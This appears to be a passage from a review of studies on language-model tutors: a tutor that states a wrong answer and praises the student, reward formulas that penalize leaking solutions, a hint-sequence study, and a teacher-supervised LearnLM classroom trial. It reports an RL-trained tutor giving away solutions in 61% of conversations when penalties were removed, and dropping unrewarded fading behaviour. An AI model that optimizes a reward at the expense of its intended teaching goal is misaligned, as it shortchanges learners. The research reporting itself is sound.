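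In one conversation that the researchers print as an example of good guidance, the trained tutor also gave the student a wrong answer. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square-root key and gets 9, and the student has to find the result they should have got. The original number was 81, so the answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor led the student to 81, stated that this was the correct answer, asked the student for it, and then congratulated the student on working it out alone. The paper's example of bad tutoring is a model that solved the same problem outright and correctly got 6,561.

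### Hiding the tutor's words from the student

Two of the same researchers later changed the test. In the method that Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, describe, the student model attempts a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It can see what it wrote during the conversation but not what the tutor wrote, as if the teacher had taken back their notes. The reward starts from the share of attempts that are right before and after tutoring:

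gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

For example, a student that goes from 40% to 70% has made half of the possible improvement, so the gain is 0.5. If the student does worse, the reward is just the drop in score. If the tutor says anything false or gives away the solution, it gets a fixed penalty instead, so a conversation like the one about the calculator should be penalized.

Under this test, stating the solution no longer raised the reward. But when Macina and colleagues removed the penalties, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Without the penalties, stating the solution didn't lower the reward either, so training did not discourage it.

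The student's gain was the same with and without the penalties, so this simulation gives no evidence that withholding teaches more. The researchers added the rule because of research on human learning, and only an experiment with people could show whether it helps.

Training also changed behaviour that the reward did not cover. The tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more than twice as often, but it largely stopped doing things that gradually withdraw support (fading), such as setting work for students to do alone. Each training conversation covered a single problem, so the tutor was not rewarded for anything that would help students only later. By Pea's definition, the loss of fading makes the tutor worse at scaffolding, even if its individual hints are better.

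### Up to four hints on a science question

Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, tested sequences of hints on 41 people, mostly university students and graduates, who answered 30 short science questions. They answered the first ten without hints. For each of the other 20, they could request up to four hints, which came from a fixed sequence in one set of ten and an adaptive sequence in the other. Mistral-Small-24B, a mid-sized open model, wrote all the hints.

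In an adaptive sequence, each hint depended on the person's wrong answers. One question asked what kind of organism *Candida* and *Trichophyton* are. A participant guessed worms, and the first hint was to think about which biological kingdom the organisms belong to. The participant then guessed bacteria, and the second hint mentioned athlete's foot and thrush, which led them to answer fungus.

People averaged 6.36 correct answers out of ten without hints, 7.61 with fixed hints and 7.88 with adaptive ones. The scores with hints show what people could do with help, since there was no unassisted test afterwards. The set without hints always came first, so some of the improvement could be due to practice with the quiz.

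People who had just made a mistake got the question right immediately after 31% of adaptive hints, compared with 24% of fixed hints. Participants also reported that 18% of adaptive hints gave the answer away, compared with 15% of fixed hints. Jangra and Muresan report that difference as significant (p = 0.021), but the percentages and the study's 1,149 hints give a p-value closer to 0.2.

People liked hints that connected a question to something they already knew. When a question asked for the most abundant metal in the earth's crust, a hint about foil and cans worked well. They disliked hints that only repeated the question, such as "Think about the process of removing an electron" for a question about the energy needed to remove one. Hints also helped little when people didn't know the words in the question, or knew the concept but couldn't remember its name.

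Some hints gave away the answer without helping people understand it. When the answer was aspirin, one hint mentioned a headache medicine beginning with "a". Like the first-letter hints for word puzzles, this narrows the search but teaches nothing about the chemistry. Some participants were happy with such hints because they wanted a good score. One found such a hint helpful but unrelated to the concept, and would have preferred one that was related. Overall, people reported learning something new from only 27% of the hints.

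The study also casts doubt on automatic measurements of leakage. A program that searched for the answer's exact wording caught only 7.5% of the hints that participants thought had given it away. A language model caught 18%, but most of the hints it flagged had not seemed like giveaways to participants. The wording search missed "It is the first element on the periodic table", for example, where the answer was hydrogen. That hint gives away the answer only to someone who knows the periodic table. The leakage rates for trained tutors come from different judges, but they weren't based on asking learners either.

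### When teachers cut the questions short

In the UK school trial, teachers checked every message LearnLM drafted as it attempted Socratic tutoring. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports that they approved 76.4% of the 3,617 messages with no change or a change of one or two characters, often to delete an emoji. The teachers found five factual errors and nothing harmful.

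LearnLM's instructions included the correct answer and an explanation of the misunderstanding behind the pupil's wrong choice, which an ordinary chatbot would have to work out. Teachers' approval also shows only that they were willing to send a message, which may still have revealed too much or too little. Most of the teachers valued LearnLM mainly for letting them support several pupils at once, and a busy teacher may approve an imperfect hint.

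Pupils who had chatted with the supervised LearnLM did nearly as well on the first question of the next topic (66.2%) as pupils who had needed no help with the previous topic (69.0%). The interval for this difference runs from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. Pupils who had received a prewritten hint scored about 13 points lower than those who had needed no help.

The teachers most often edited LearnLM's drafts to adjust the pacing, typically to let a pupil who had found the right answer move on. In one case, the draft asked such a pupil to explain why the answer was right. The teacher replaced the question with an explanation that, after subtracting 3, you multiply the whole of *p* − 3 by 4.

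When a pupil knew the answer, LearnLM's instructions let the model either return them to the lesson or "dig deeper" in case they were guessing. Both are reasonable, but the instructions did not limit the number of questions, whereas the tutor in the fence experiment was limited to six replies. Six may not be the best number, but a fixed limit prevents a tutor from asking questions indefinitely.
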